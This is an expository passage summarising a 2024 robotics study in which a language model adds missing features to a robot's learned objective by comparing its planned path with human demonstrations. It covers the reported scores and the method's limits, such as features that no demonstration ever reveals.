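*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to extend the list of features automatically. The robot starts with a few features, learns weights for them from the demonstrations and plans the best path according to those weights. A language model compares this path with the demonstration, suggests one feature that could explain the difference, and writes a short program to calculate it. The robot adds the feature, learns the weights again and repeats the process until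 its path is close enough to the demonstration. The robot therefore treats a feature as irrelevant until it finds evidence in the demonstrations that the feature matters, which is the opposite of the most specific guess.

In a simulation where a robot arm had to keep a cup away from a laptop while moving to a new destination, comparing paths led to a score of 0.90 out of 1. The score was 0.53 when the language model proposed all the features at once from a description of the task, 0.63 when it also chose the weights, and 0.37 for random paths. Without a demonstration to explain, the model tended to propose many irrelevant features. Comparing paths was no better when the arm had to keep away from a person, scoring 0.66 against 0.67 when the language model chose both features and weights.

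Peng and colleagues note that the method works only when the language model's expectations agree with what the person wants. It also needs a visible difference between the robot's behaviour and the teacher's. If every ball in the room is green, a robot that does not represent colour will still pick up green balls, as the teacher did, and the language model will have no discrepancy from which to infer that colour is missing.

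The robot also needs a way to tell when the list is complete. In their simulations, Peng and colleagues compared the two paths using the true list of relevant features, which a real robot would not have. They suggest that a person could watch the robot and judge whether it is behaving correctly. That person would notice a missing feature only in a scene where it changed what the robot did. Someone who watched the robot collect balls in the green room would therefore approve, whether or not they would have minded a red one.
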